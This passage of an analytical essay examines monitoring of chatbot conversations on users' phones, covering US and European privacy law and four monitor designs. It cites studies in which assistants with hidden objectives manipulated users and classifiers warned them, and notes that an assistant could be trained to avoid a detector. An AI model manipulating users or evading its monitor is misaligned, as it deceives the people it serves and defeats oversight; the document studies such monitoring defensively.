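*United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, shows how far this freedom goes. Carsten Rosenow used Yahoo and Facebook messages to arrange the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines. Yahoo investigated its users after a tip from a money-transfer company, and reported him. Facebook searched his account because an FBI agent had sent it a subpoena marked "child safety", which automatically triggered a review. The agent had not known this would happen, but acknowledged that it gave her information she would otherwise have needed a warrant to get.

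Rosenow argued that both companies had acted as agents of the government. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the government had known of and accepted the searches, and whether the companies had searched to help the police or for their own purposes. It found that the government had neither taken part in the searches nor encouraged them, and that both companies had business reasons to remove abusers. Yahoo, for example, feared losing advertisers. Judge Susan Graber dissented on Yahoo because she thought its motive depended on the police enforcing the law. The court later amended its opinion but refused to rehear the case.

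The law requires the companies to report child abuse material, but not to look for it. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," the Ninth Circuit wrote. The reporting duty therefore did not turn the companies' searches into government searches.

A law that required a monitor on every phone would remove that freedom. The court contrasted Rosenow's case with *Skinner* (1989), in which the Supreme Court considered drug tests by private railways. The Supreme Court treated even the tests that were optional for the railways as government searches, because the regulations overrode state laws and union agreements, stopped railways from bargaining away their right to test, and forbade workers to refuse. A law that merely allowed local monitors could therefore also turn their monitoring into a government search if it barred companies from promising not to install one.

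A government search can still be legal without a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to prosecute workers. But in *Ferguson* (2001), it rejected a scheme in which a state hospital tested pregnant patients for drugs and threatened them with arrest to push them into treatment. A compulsory monitor would be closer to the railway tests if it only displayed a helpline, and closer to the hospital's scheme if it reported to the police.

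The government could also cite *Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a chemical test was not a search if it could reveal only whether a powder was cocaine, since nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. Matching a file against known abuse images is fairly similar. But a text classifier also flags legal conversations in which the user does have a legitimate privacy interest, such as a novelist's question about poison.

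*Rosenow* may also give less protection to a company that scans phones. The court relied partly on a federal law that lets providers look at information on their own servers. If a conversation never leaves the phone, the company would probably need the owner's consent to examine it.

### What the police can open

Once a private party has searched something, the police can repeat the search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing new, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. So if an employee of an AI company reads a chat and sends it to the police, officers can read the same chat without a warrant.

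Appeals courts disagree about how the rule applies when only software has examined the content. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but no employee had viewed. By that reasoning, officers who received only the label "violence" from a phone would need a warrant to read the conversation.

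They might struggle to get a warrant, because a judge must find a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In the earlier example of monitoring for rare threats, a flag had only about a 0.09% chance of being right. Courts have not turned "fair probability" into a percentage, but 0.09% is surely too low. Adding a second, independent classifier raised the figure to 45%, which would at least be arguable.

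### Does telling a chatbot mean giving up privacy?

In the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The original cases were about a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and the numbers someone had dialled on a landline. If the doctrine covered AI chats, the Constitution would not stop the police from getting Martin's conversations from his provider without a warrant.

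The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter* (2018), holding that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. These records revealed far more than bank slips, and people could hardly avoid creating them if they carried a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. On 29 June, six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the location data was a search, even though it covered only two hours. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

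The government argued that Chatrie chose to switch on Google's Location History. The majority replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, and that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. It compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

*Chatrie* helps the case for protecting AI chats, although it did not concern them. In 2025, de Mello Barreto applied the reasoning in *Carpenter* to chatbots. He thought the intimacy of the conversations favoured protection, but that the argument was weaker because people consciously type their questions, whereas a phone records its location automatically. That difference matters much less after *Chatrie*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority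 meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for smartphone apps.

The law firm Perkins Coie calls the protection of chatbot conversations an open question. EFF argues that the Constitution requires a warrant for these conversations, and Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) argues that the federal Stored Communications Act does too. On the other side, the lawyer Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Typing a question into a search engine is quite similar to typing it into a chatbot.

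In practice, investigators have at least sometimes obtained warrants. The first known federal warrant for a user's ChatGPT history became public in Maine in autumn 2025, according to Best Lawyers.

#### When nothing leaves the phone

If a conversation stays on the phone, the third-party doctrine does not apply, because the user has not shared the conversation with a third party. The police would need the phone itself, and since *Riley v. California* (2014) they have generally needed a warrant to search one, even after arresting its owner.

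Local storage also makes mass searches harder. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The chatbot equivalent would be a warrant demanding the identity of anyone who typed a particular prompt, which *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls a reverse-prompt warrant. A provider that didn't have the prompts could not comply.

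But if phones sent flags to the provider, the flags would form a new central record. The police could ask the provider to identify every user in a town who had a "violence" flag, even if it had none of the conversations. *Chatrie* suggests that this would be a search too, because the majority said the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" the government obtains. The Fourth Amendment would not protect users if the provider volunteered the flags.

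### The case for copying the banking rules

De Mello Barreto thinks the US government could require some monitoring if it drew the rules narrowly. His model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto says it did so because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records were clearly connected to law enforcement.

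An AI version could look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. De Mello Barreto suggests that the law could also:

- prohibit companies from sending on unflagged conversations in bulk;
- require them to delete the data after a set time, unless a warrant preserved it;
- stop the police from using it for anything except preventing catastrophic harm;
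- set up independent boards to watch for scope creep; and
- let people sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

A local monitor would suit part of this plan well, because unflagged conversations could stay on the phone. The ban on other uses is also valuable, because without it the police could use a search for bioweapons to find drug users.

The comparison with banks has become weaker, though. De Mello Barreto himself accepts that chats can expose intimate thoughts in a way that bank records do not, and that blanket monitoring might therefore be unconstitutional. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both distinguish sensitive digital records from bank records for this reason. A bank also keeps records of its own dealings with customers, whereas a compulsory local monitor would put the record-keeper on people's own devices. Narrowing the list of harms does not reduce the number of people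 monitored, because a monitor that looks only for bioweapons still has to check everyone's messages, including Martin's about his daughter.

### Searching everyone first

The main civil-liberties objection is that the police are supposed to have a reason for suspicion before they search. To get a warrant, they must show a judge probable cause and describe what they want to search. EFF objects to geofence and keyword warrants because they instead make a company search everyone's data to find a suspect. Macdonald (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that geofence warrants "reverse the logic of most investigations".

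A compulsory monitor on every phone would reverse it more completely. The Virginia police knew someone had robbed a bank, and they began with 19 phones. A monitor would examine everybody's conversations all the time, before there was any crime to investigate.

Supporters could argue that most people lose very little because no officer reads the unflagged chats. A check that leaves no trace and informs nobody is indeed less harmful than a detective reading someone's diary. But a warrant also limits whom the government may examine at all, and deleting the negative results does not restore that limit. Most flags would also be false, so officers would read many innocent people's chats.

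*Chatrie* also shows why it helps to have someone who can object, a safeguard that would be missing if a phone reported automatically. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who would have ruled the later stages of the search unlawful, pointed out that the police initially wanted further data on all 19 devices. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

### The position in Europe

European human-rights law limits governments, and EU law also restricts companies directly. Companies therefore need a legal justification to monitor their users too, which makes the legal difference between voluntary and compulsory monitoring smaller than in the United States.

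The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 bars anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or intercepting communications, unless the users consent or a specific legal exception applies. Messaging companies therefore needed the EU's temporary law allowing them to scan messages. The rule probably doesn't cover ordinary chats with an assistant, since they are not communications between people.

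But the directive also generally requires a company to get the user's consent before storing information on their device or accessing information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Cookie banners exist because of this rule. A user who switches on warnings about a manipulative chatbot has requested the service. A monitor that sends flags to the provider for the provider's own purposes would be much harder to fit within the exception.

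Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can be responsible for processing personal data it never sees if it decides why and how the processing happens, so keeping conversations on the phone wouldn't necessarily exempt the provider. It would help the provider meet the requirement to collect no more data than necessary, since the provider would receive a label instead of a transcript. But a label such as "self-harm" would probably count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. The regulation also restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are made by software alone, so an automatic ban or police report would be risky. A human reviewer could reduce that risk, but would need to read more of the conversation.

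#### Podchasov v. Russia

The most relevant human-rights judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all messages for six months, give the security services access to them and help decrypt any that were encrypted. In 2017, the security service ordered Telegram to provide information for decrypting the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused because the suspects had switched on end-to-end encryption, which it could not break without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, an ordinary Telegram user, challenged the order.

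The judges ruled that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. They objected that the storage rule covered everyone, including people not suspected of anything, and that the security services could access messages directly without showing the company a court's authorisation. They also found the decryption duty disproportionate because decrypting a few users' messages risked weakening encryption for all users.

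A government that required local monitors could point out that its case differs because the monitors would leave the encryption intact, store no messages centrally and disclose only flags. The judges also accepted that confidentiality must sometimes give way to the prevention of crime.

Those are real differences, but the monitor would still examine everyone, including people not suspected of anything, which was one of the judges' main complaints. They also noted a UN report's warning that a general duty to monitor could make providers "seek access to messages before they are encrypted". Client-side scanning does this. The judgment doesn't settle whether such scanning is lawful, but a government would probably need strict limits on the targets and independent control over who received the flags. A compulsory warning visible only to the user would be easier to defend, since the government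 would learn nothing from it.

### Could a monitor get its provider sued?

Christakis and Swire point out that lawsuits over what a provider knew, such as those filed against OpenAI in California in April 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, give providers a reason to monitor less. The more carefully a provider monitors conversations for danger, the more evidence it collects that could later be used against it.

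A provider that cannot read conversations is less likely to be held liable for them. Christakis and Swire summarise this as "no knowledge, no liability", though they don't think the protection is complete. A plaintiff could still argue that the provider should have known its assistant was dangerous and acted. Christakis and Swire expect the legal argument to move from how the provider handled a particular chat to how it designed the assistant and its classifiers.

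The provider learns nothing about a conversation from a flag that stays on the phone, but the flag leaves evidence. Suppose Martin finds his wife and attacks her. Her lawyers obtain his phone and discover that the provider's monitor flagged the conversation as possible stalking, yet the assistant kept answering his questions. The provider could truthfully say that none of its staff knew, but the lawyers could reply that its software had detected the danger and that the company had designed the assistant to continue regardless.

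The provider would be safest if it made the assistant stop helping whenever the monitor raises a serious flag. It could spend less by keeping no flags or having no monitor, but courts could discourage this by treating a lack of reasonable safeguards as a design fault.

If the provider received monthly totals, it still wouldn't know about Martin. But if those totals showed that its assistant often continued after a stalking flag, the provider would find it hard to claim it was unaware of the problem.

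### Could the police seize the flags?

Police who have a warrant to search a phone can generally look for flags on it, just as they can look for messages. They may not need a warrant if the owner agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a case in which police said a suspect gave them his passcode and consented to a search. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. US courts disagree about when the police can force a suspect to reveal a passcode.

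A list of flags, like any running note the monitor kept, would take officers straight to the most alarming things the owner had typed. The list might also remain after he had deleted the conversations. Officers might give the monitor's verdict more weight than it deserves, because a flag from the owner's own phone sounds like independent evidence.

US investigators can tell a provider to preserve a user's records while they apply for a court order, which can defeat the user's attempts to delete them. Keeping the list only on the phone blocks this common way of obtaining records, because the provider has no copy to preserve. But if the phone backs up its contents to the cloud, the list might end up on a company's server anyway.

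People other than the police might also want the list. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* warns that an ordinary person's chats can become evidence in their divorce, and that no special "AI privilege" protects them. In the custody dispute, Martin's wife could ask the court to make him hand over the list. An app that erased flags after a week would leave her lawyers and the police with much less to find. It would also erase evidence a family might need to prove that an assistant had encouraged someone to kill himself.

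## Which designs come closest to oversight without surveillance?

Scheffler and Mayer, in *SoK*, a 2023 survey of 119 papers on moderating encrypted content, divide monitoring systems by what they reveal. A system has full client privacy if its checks give the provider and other third parties no new information. It has partial client privacy if it makes an exception for whatever the detector flags. Four designs cover most of the range:

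- The monitor warns the user and tells nobody else.
- The user can choose to send a flagged exchange to a reviewer, with proof that it is authentic.
- The phone contributes to statistics, with enough random noise to hide its own answer.
- The phone automatically reports flagged conversations to the provider.

The same tests apply to each design: how much harm a mistaken flag does, how people could get around the monitor, how easily someone could widen its scope, and who learns about the user. Each design also gives up some safety, mostly when the danger comes from the user.

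### A warning that only the user sees

In this design, the monitor reads both sides of the conversation, shows its warnings in the chat and sends nothing off the device. It could check the user as well as the assistant, but the best evidence that such warnings work comes from checking the assistant.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the assistant's objective than those of people who saw no labels. Every participant had a manipulative assistant, so the result doesn't show how much false warnings would damage trust in an honest one.

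*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested how warnings affect people's choices. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an assistant that tried to steer them at set points, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. For one group, a cartoon dog barked whenever a classifier detected steering, and the user could dismiss the alert. This group followed the steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warnings.

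When users instead had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, they followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect either. Across all groups, 80% of participants never marked a manipulative message, although they had a button for it. The dismissable warnings apparently changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation, so a monitor like this probably has to keep running.

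Neither experiment tested a monitor on a phone. The dog relied on a 70-billion-parameter model on the researchers' server. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model with public weights so that a smaller one could later replace it on the user's device, but small classifiers are weaker at judging an assistant's replies.

A mistaken warning distracts the user only briefly, and a user who wants the warnings has no reason to evade them. The main risk is an update that adds a way to report, which Scheffler and Mayer say would take only a small change to the code.

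This design cannot alert anyone about a user who doesn't want to be stopped. Martin, the separated father, could read a warning about stalking and keep looking for his daughter's school. Even if the assistant refused to help him, nobody else would know he was looking.

#### Removing private details before they leave

A warning on the phone doesn't stop the provider of an ordinary cloud assistant from reading the chat. A "gatekeeper", a small model on the user's own machine, can reduce what the provider learns by rewriting each prompt to remove private details before sending it to the cloud.

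Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Your Conversations*, tested two local gatekeepers, of 2.2 and 5.4 gigabytes, designed to remove private details from questions before they reach OpenAI's GPT-4o. Thirty-nine students and university staff each asked six health questions containing invented private details. The participants strongly agreed that the gatekeeper had removed those details and kept the meaning of their questions. It added a few seconds, which most found acceptable. But the study relied on participants' impressions and had no objective measure of privacy. It also used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so a phone might be slower.

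In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often private details leaked, using 1,300 invented prompts. Their best system answered simple requests on the local machine and replaced or rephrased private details in the rest before sending them to the cloud. On prompts full of names, addresses and similar details, only 0.6% of the details leaked, even in part, largely because the local model answered 94% of those prompts itself. When the system sent every prompt to the cloud and only replaced the details it detected, 15.3% leaked.

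Some prompts identify a person without naming them, for example by mentioning a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. The best system still leaked 43.6% of these clues, along with 31.3% of the sensitive details in proprietary code. Martin has the same problem, because anyone who knew his family could recognise the custody dispute even with every name removed.

OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that can run on the user's own machine and detects eight kinds of personal detail, including names, addresses and passwords. OpenAI reports an F1 score above 97 on a corrected test set, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter*. The model scored 0.58 on *RedactionBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with its own scoring system. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the model struggles with languages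 other than English and that OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses.

A gatekeeper doesn't check prompts for danger, and the provider still knows which account each prompt came from. Using a gatekeeper could also make the provider's own safety checks less useful. If someone typed a plan to attack a named person, the gatekeeper might remove the name, which the police would need to warn the victim.

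### A report that the user chooses to send

Suppose an assistant has encouraged a woman to stop taking her medication. Her monitor flags the exchange, and she wants to show it to a regulator or the provider. Screenshots and screen recordings are easy to forge, as *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) points out, so the recipient needs another way to tell that the exchange is real.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, propose a system for oversight without surveillance. They note that chat records are already appearing in court. In one criminal case, investigators cited a defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent, and in two lawsuits, the plaintiffs submitted whole conversations as evidence that the product was defective. None of these records had a cryptographic guarantee that they were complete or unaltered.

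In the VCT system, each question and its answer get a joint fingerprint, which also covers the fingerprint of the previous exchange. If anyone alters an exchange, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next. The user's device and the provider's server both sign a fingerprint that covers the whole account. To share part of a conversation:

1. The user selects some exchanges, and the server sends proof that they belong to the signed record.
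2. The server puts the selected exchanges into a new chain, and signs its last fingerprint and the time.
3. The user's device recalculates the fingerprint, checks the server's signature and adds its own.
4. The recipient repeats the calculation and checks both signatures.

The prototype's cryptographic steps took at most a few milliseconds, and the extra data increased storage for a 21-kilobyte conversation by 0.9%. But the provider has to sign at the moment of sharing, so it could stall a complaint about its own assistant.

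A real exchange can still mislead if the user leaves out what came before it. The new chain contains no links to the rest of the conversation, so the recipient can't tell how much is missing. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) addresses this problem in messages between people. In its example, Bob replies to an earlier message from Alice just after she mentions a loss. If she reports the chat without the earlier message, his reply seems to mock her.

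One design builds on message franking, a method that lets a moderator verify that someone really sent a reported message. The platform stamps every message with a running count of how many messages each person has sent and received. These counts let a moderator reconstruct the order of the reported messages and see how many are missing, without learning the contents of the missing ones.

Franking assumes that the platform is honest, which is a problem when the complaint is about the platform's own assistant. VCT's signatures work better in that case because the provider can't later deny what its assistant wrote. But anyone who gets a signed VCT report, including a thief or a hostile spouse, can prove that it is real. With franking, only the participants and the moderator can verify the messages. A good system for AI chats would probably show how many messages are missing and have both parties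 sign the exchange.

A mistaken flag does little harm in this design, because the user sees it first and can decline to send anything. The provider also can't widen the scope by changing a target list. But it could collect more than the user meant to share. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that in 2025, a thumbs up or down on a single ChatGPT reply allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic kept conversations with feedback for up to ten years. A report should include only the exchanges the user selects, and the recipient should delete them once it has dealt with the complaint.

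Users also have to be free to refuse to share a report. A police officer, an employer or a controlling partner could demand one, and the proof of authenticity would make it more valuable to them.

Relying on users to send reports leaves almost as large a safety gap as a private warning does, because the users who most need stopping are the least likely to send one. However, if one user reports that the assistant gave tactical advice for a shooting, the provider can fix that fault for everyone, including users who would have wanted the advice.

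### Statistics with noise

Randomised response lets a provider estimate how often its monitor raises flags without learning whose phones raised them. Each phone reports whether it raised a flag, but sometimes gives the wrong answer at random.

Suppose each device reports whether it flagged a conversation this month, giving the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" might therefore come from a device that flagged a conversation or from one of the many that didn't but gave the wrong answer.

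The provider can still estimate the total. Let s be the true share of devices with a flag, and y the expected share that answer yes. Three quarters of the devices with a flag answer yes, and so do a quarter of the others:

y = 3/4 × s + 1/4 × (1 − s) = 1/4 + s/2

Rearranging gives:

s = 2y − 1/2

If 0.1% of a million devices have a flag, about 750 of those 1,000 devices answer yes, as do about 249,750 of the other 999,000, for a total of about 250,500. If no device had a flag, the expected total would be 250,000, so the provider is looking for a difference of 500 in a total that varies by chance.

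The size of this variation follows from the probabilities. Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, whether or not the device has a flag. With n devices answering independently, the standard error of the yes share is √(3/(16n)). The formula for s doubles y, so it doubles the error too, and a 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors:

margin = 1.96 × 2 × √(3/(16n)) = 1.96 × √(3/(4n))

With a million devices, the margin is about 0.17 percentage points. That is larger than the 0.1% share the provider is trying to measure, so the provider couldn't be confident that any device had a flag. With 100 million devices, the margin falls to about 0.017 points, and the provider could estimate the share as between roughly 0.083% and 0.117%. A hundred times as many devices makes the estimate only ten times as precise, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of devices.

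Figures like these show trends without identifying anyone. With 100 million devices, a rise from 0.10% to 0.13% between two months would be detectable despite the noise. But a yes from a particular phone raises the chance that it has a flag only from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

This protection weakens if the provider can link a phone's answers over time. Suppose some phones have a flag every month, like the novelist's, and the rest never do. If one phone answers yes in nine months out of twelve, the chance that it is one of the flagged phones rises from 0.1% to about 42%. The phone should therefore send its answers without a name or account number, through a relay that hides where they came from, and limit how many it sends.

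The figures count flags, and some flags may be wrong. If the monitor wrongly flags many crime novels, a rise might only mean that more people are writing them. The phone could also ask its owner whether each warning was mistaken and send the answer with random noise added. Scheffler and Mayer recommend private statistics of this general kind because the statistics would let providers improve their detectors and the public check claims about false positives.

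People can also corrupt the figures. If 1,000 of a million phones had no flags but always answered yes, they would add about 0.15 percentage points to the estimate, more than the entire true figure in the example. A government could also widen the scope by having the phones answer a question about planned protests and comparing towns. The police might then watch the town with the highest figure, even though no individual would stand out.

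The statistics could show that conversations about planning attacks had become more common, and perhaps that a new version of the assistant was encouraging them, but they can't identify a particular user who is planning one.

### An automatic report to the provider

The phone can also report a flagged conversation without asking its owner. A fairly careful version would look only for planned violence against other people, and wait until it had flagged several conversations for different reasons. It would then send both sides of the relevant exchange to a trained reviewer, who would read them before anyone contacted the police.

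This system has partial client privacy, and the degree depends on the detector. Scheffler and Mayer distinguish between the content a system is supposed to reveal and the content it actually reveals. A harmless conversation that the detector flags loses as much protection as a threat does. In the papers they surveyed, detectors based on machine learning typically had false positive rates of 1% to 10%. Newer detectors can do better, but at a 1% rate, only about one in 11,000 flagged conversations would be a threat in the earlier example, where threats make up one in a million conversations.

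The harm from a mistake can also last a long time. In 2025, Anthropic kept prompts and replies flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Mireshghallah and Li. A provider that received flags from phones could set a much shorter limit and delete a report as soon as a reviewer dismissed it.

Users also need to know about a report to challenge it. Scheffler and Mayer found that some systems that report to a server cannot ensure that they do. They describe a proposal for scanning images in which users always learn that someone has seen their content, but only after a delay. The delay could give the police time to prevent an attack, and the notice would let people the monitor had wrongly flagged appeal.

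Only this one of the four designs can alert someone to a dangerous user against that user's wishes. But determined users can avoid the monitor, and others may stop confiding in the assistant. Scheffler and Mayer don't endorse any design, but they are especially worried about those that disclose users' content, and consider none of them trustworthy enough to deploy yet.

### How the four designs compare

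| | Private warning | Report with proof | Noisy statistics | Automatic report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistaken flag | A puzzling message | The user can decline to send it | A slightly wrong total | A stranger reads the chat, and the user may lose an account or meet the police |
| Main way to defeat it | Train the assistant to avoid the detector | Leave out context | Send false answers | Use another assistant |
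| Main way to widen it | Add a reporting route | Pressure users to share | Ask about a new subject | Add a new target |
| Who learns of the flag | The user | A reviewer the user chooses | Nobody, if the phone's answers stay unlinked | The provider, and perhaps the police |
| If the user is the danger | The user can ignore it | The user won't send it | It shows a trend but no name | Someone may be able to act |

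The private warning comes closest to oversight without surveillance, especially when it checks the assistant. It also works well with the next two designs, since the same phone could warn its owner, offer to send a signed report and contribute a noisy answer to the monthly figures. Together, these would help the user and give the provider evidence about its product.

With that combination, the provider cannot identify a user who is planning violence. An assistant in a sealed server could still refuse to help, and an ordinary cloud provider could still refer the user to the police because it can read the chat. If neither is enough, the remaining option is an automatic report, which brings back surveillance for everyone using the monitored assistant.

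### How outsiders could check the claims

Any of these designs could behave differently from its description. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that running a model on the device determines only where the computation happens. A local meeting assistant can still combine someone's calendar with their email and infer a sensitive fact that appears in neither. It can store that fact, put it in a message to someone else, or pass a difficult request to the cloud. An update can change any of this behavior. Other people, such as an abusive partner or an employer's administrator, may also have access to the device.

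The audit method starts by defining exactly which feature to examine. The auditor lists what the feature reads and stores, where it can send data, and what an update could change. The list also includes connections to other systems, so a company can't improve its result by omitting the cloud backup.

The auditor then rates five things from 0 to 3: how well the feature limits the data it uses, keeps different parts of a person's life separate, controls what it remembers, handles outside tools and cloud connections, and makes someone accountable for changes. The auditor also grades the evidence for each rating. A promise in a privacy policy gets the lowest grade, and the highest requires tests designed to break the protection, which the auditor repeated after changes. If evidence is missing, the rating is "undetermined", since a missing document doesn't prove that a protection is absent.

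Chung and Badhe applied this to four features. Apple's Foundation Models lets apps use a language model on the device. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a sealed server system. Android's AICore runs Google's small Gemini Nano model on the phone. Microsoft's Recall saves searchable snapshots of a Windows user's screen.

| Feature | Data use | Separation | Memory | Outside connections | Accountability |
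|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The scores of 1 for data use and separation mean that the companies document broad limits, such as keeping apps' requests apart, but not limits for each task. The documents do not establish whether users would get adequate notice when a feature contacted another service or used a tool. Microsoft, for example, says that Recall stores and analyses its snapshots without the cloud, but related functions, such as feedback and web-information requests, have their own outside connections.

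Apple's on-device system doesn't beat its cloud system on any of the five measures, which supports the argument that local processing isn't enough. Chung and Badhe used public documents and tested no devices, so a low rating may only mean that a company has published little evidence. The table therefore doesn't rank the products by how private they are. Chung and Badhe also work for Google, which makes one of the four features. They have not applied the method to a safety monitor, but it would suit one well.

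#### Testing a real monitor

An auditor would first need to confirm that people's phones run the published software. With reproducible builds, which Meta's sealed server lacked when Trail of Bits reviewed it, anyone could compile the monitor's source code and compare the result with the installed version. The comparison would also have to cover the classifier and any written rules. If the monitor downloads new rules later, a match on the day of the audit wouldn't show what it looks for afterward.

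The auditor could then inspect the traffic by holding invented conversations on a test phone, some harmless and some that should raise a flag, and recording everything the phone sent. If the phone only gives private warnings, it should send nothing about either kind. If it reports noisy statistics, she could run 1,000 separate trials on conversations that raise a flag and expect roughly 750 yes answers. If she got 990, the phone would be adding far too little noise.

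Phones normally encrypt their traffic, so the company would have to let auditors read what the auditors' own test devices send. Even then, a monitor might send data only in a certain country or after several weeks. Chung and Badhe warn that a clean result can give false assurance if nobody knows which connections the test covered.

To test deletion, the auditor could plant an invented threat in a conversation, let the monitor flag it, and then delete the conversation. Chung and Badhe would have her search everywhere a trace might remain, including summaries, search indexes, temporary files and logs. For a conversation monitor, she would need to check the flag itself, any running note about the user and the cloud backup. The audit's records need protection too, because a detailed log of what a monitor detected could reveal as much as the monitor's list of flags.

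These tests protect better against carelessness than against deliberate fraud. Chung and Badhe assume that the company behind the operating system isn't trying to steal all its users' data. If it were, it could install a hostile update and forge the evidence that auditors rely on.

Every update needs to be tested again. Chung and Badhe suggest running the same tests on the old and new versions and looking for any recipient that appears only in the new one. The auditor would then check whether the company had reviewed the change and told users about it. If a test device returns no result, she should record it as missing instead of assuming that nothing happened. Phones could keep running the last version that passed until a newer one did.
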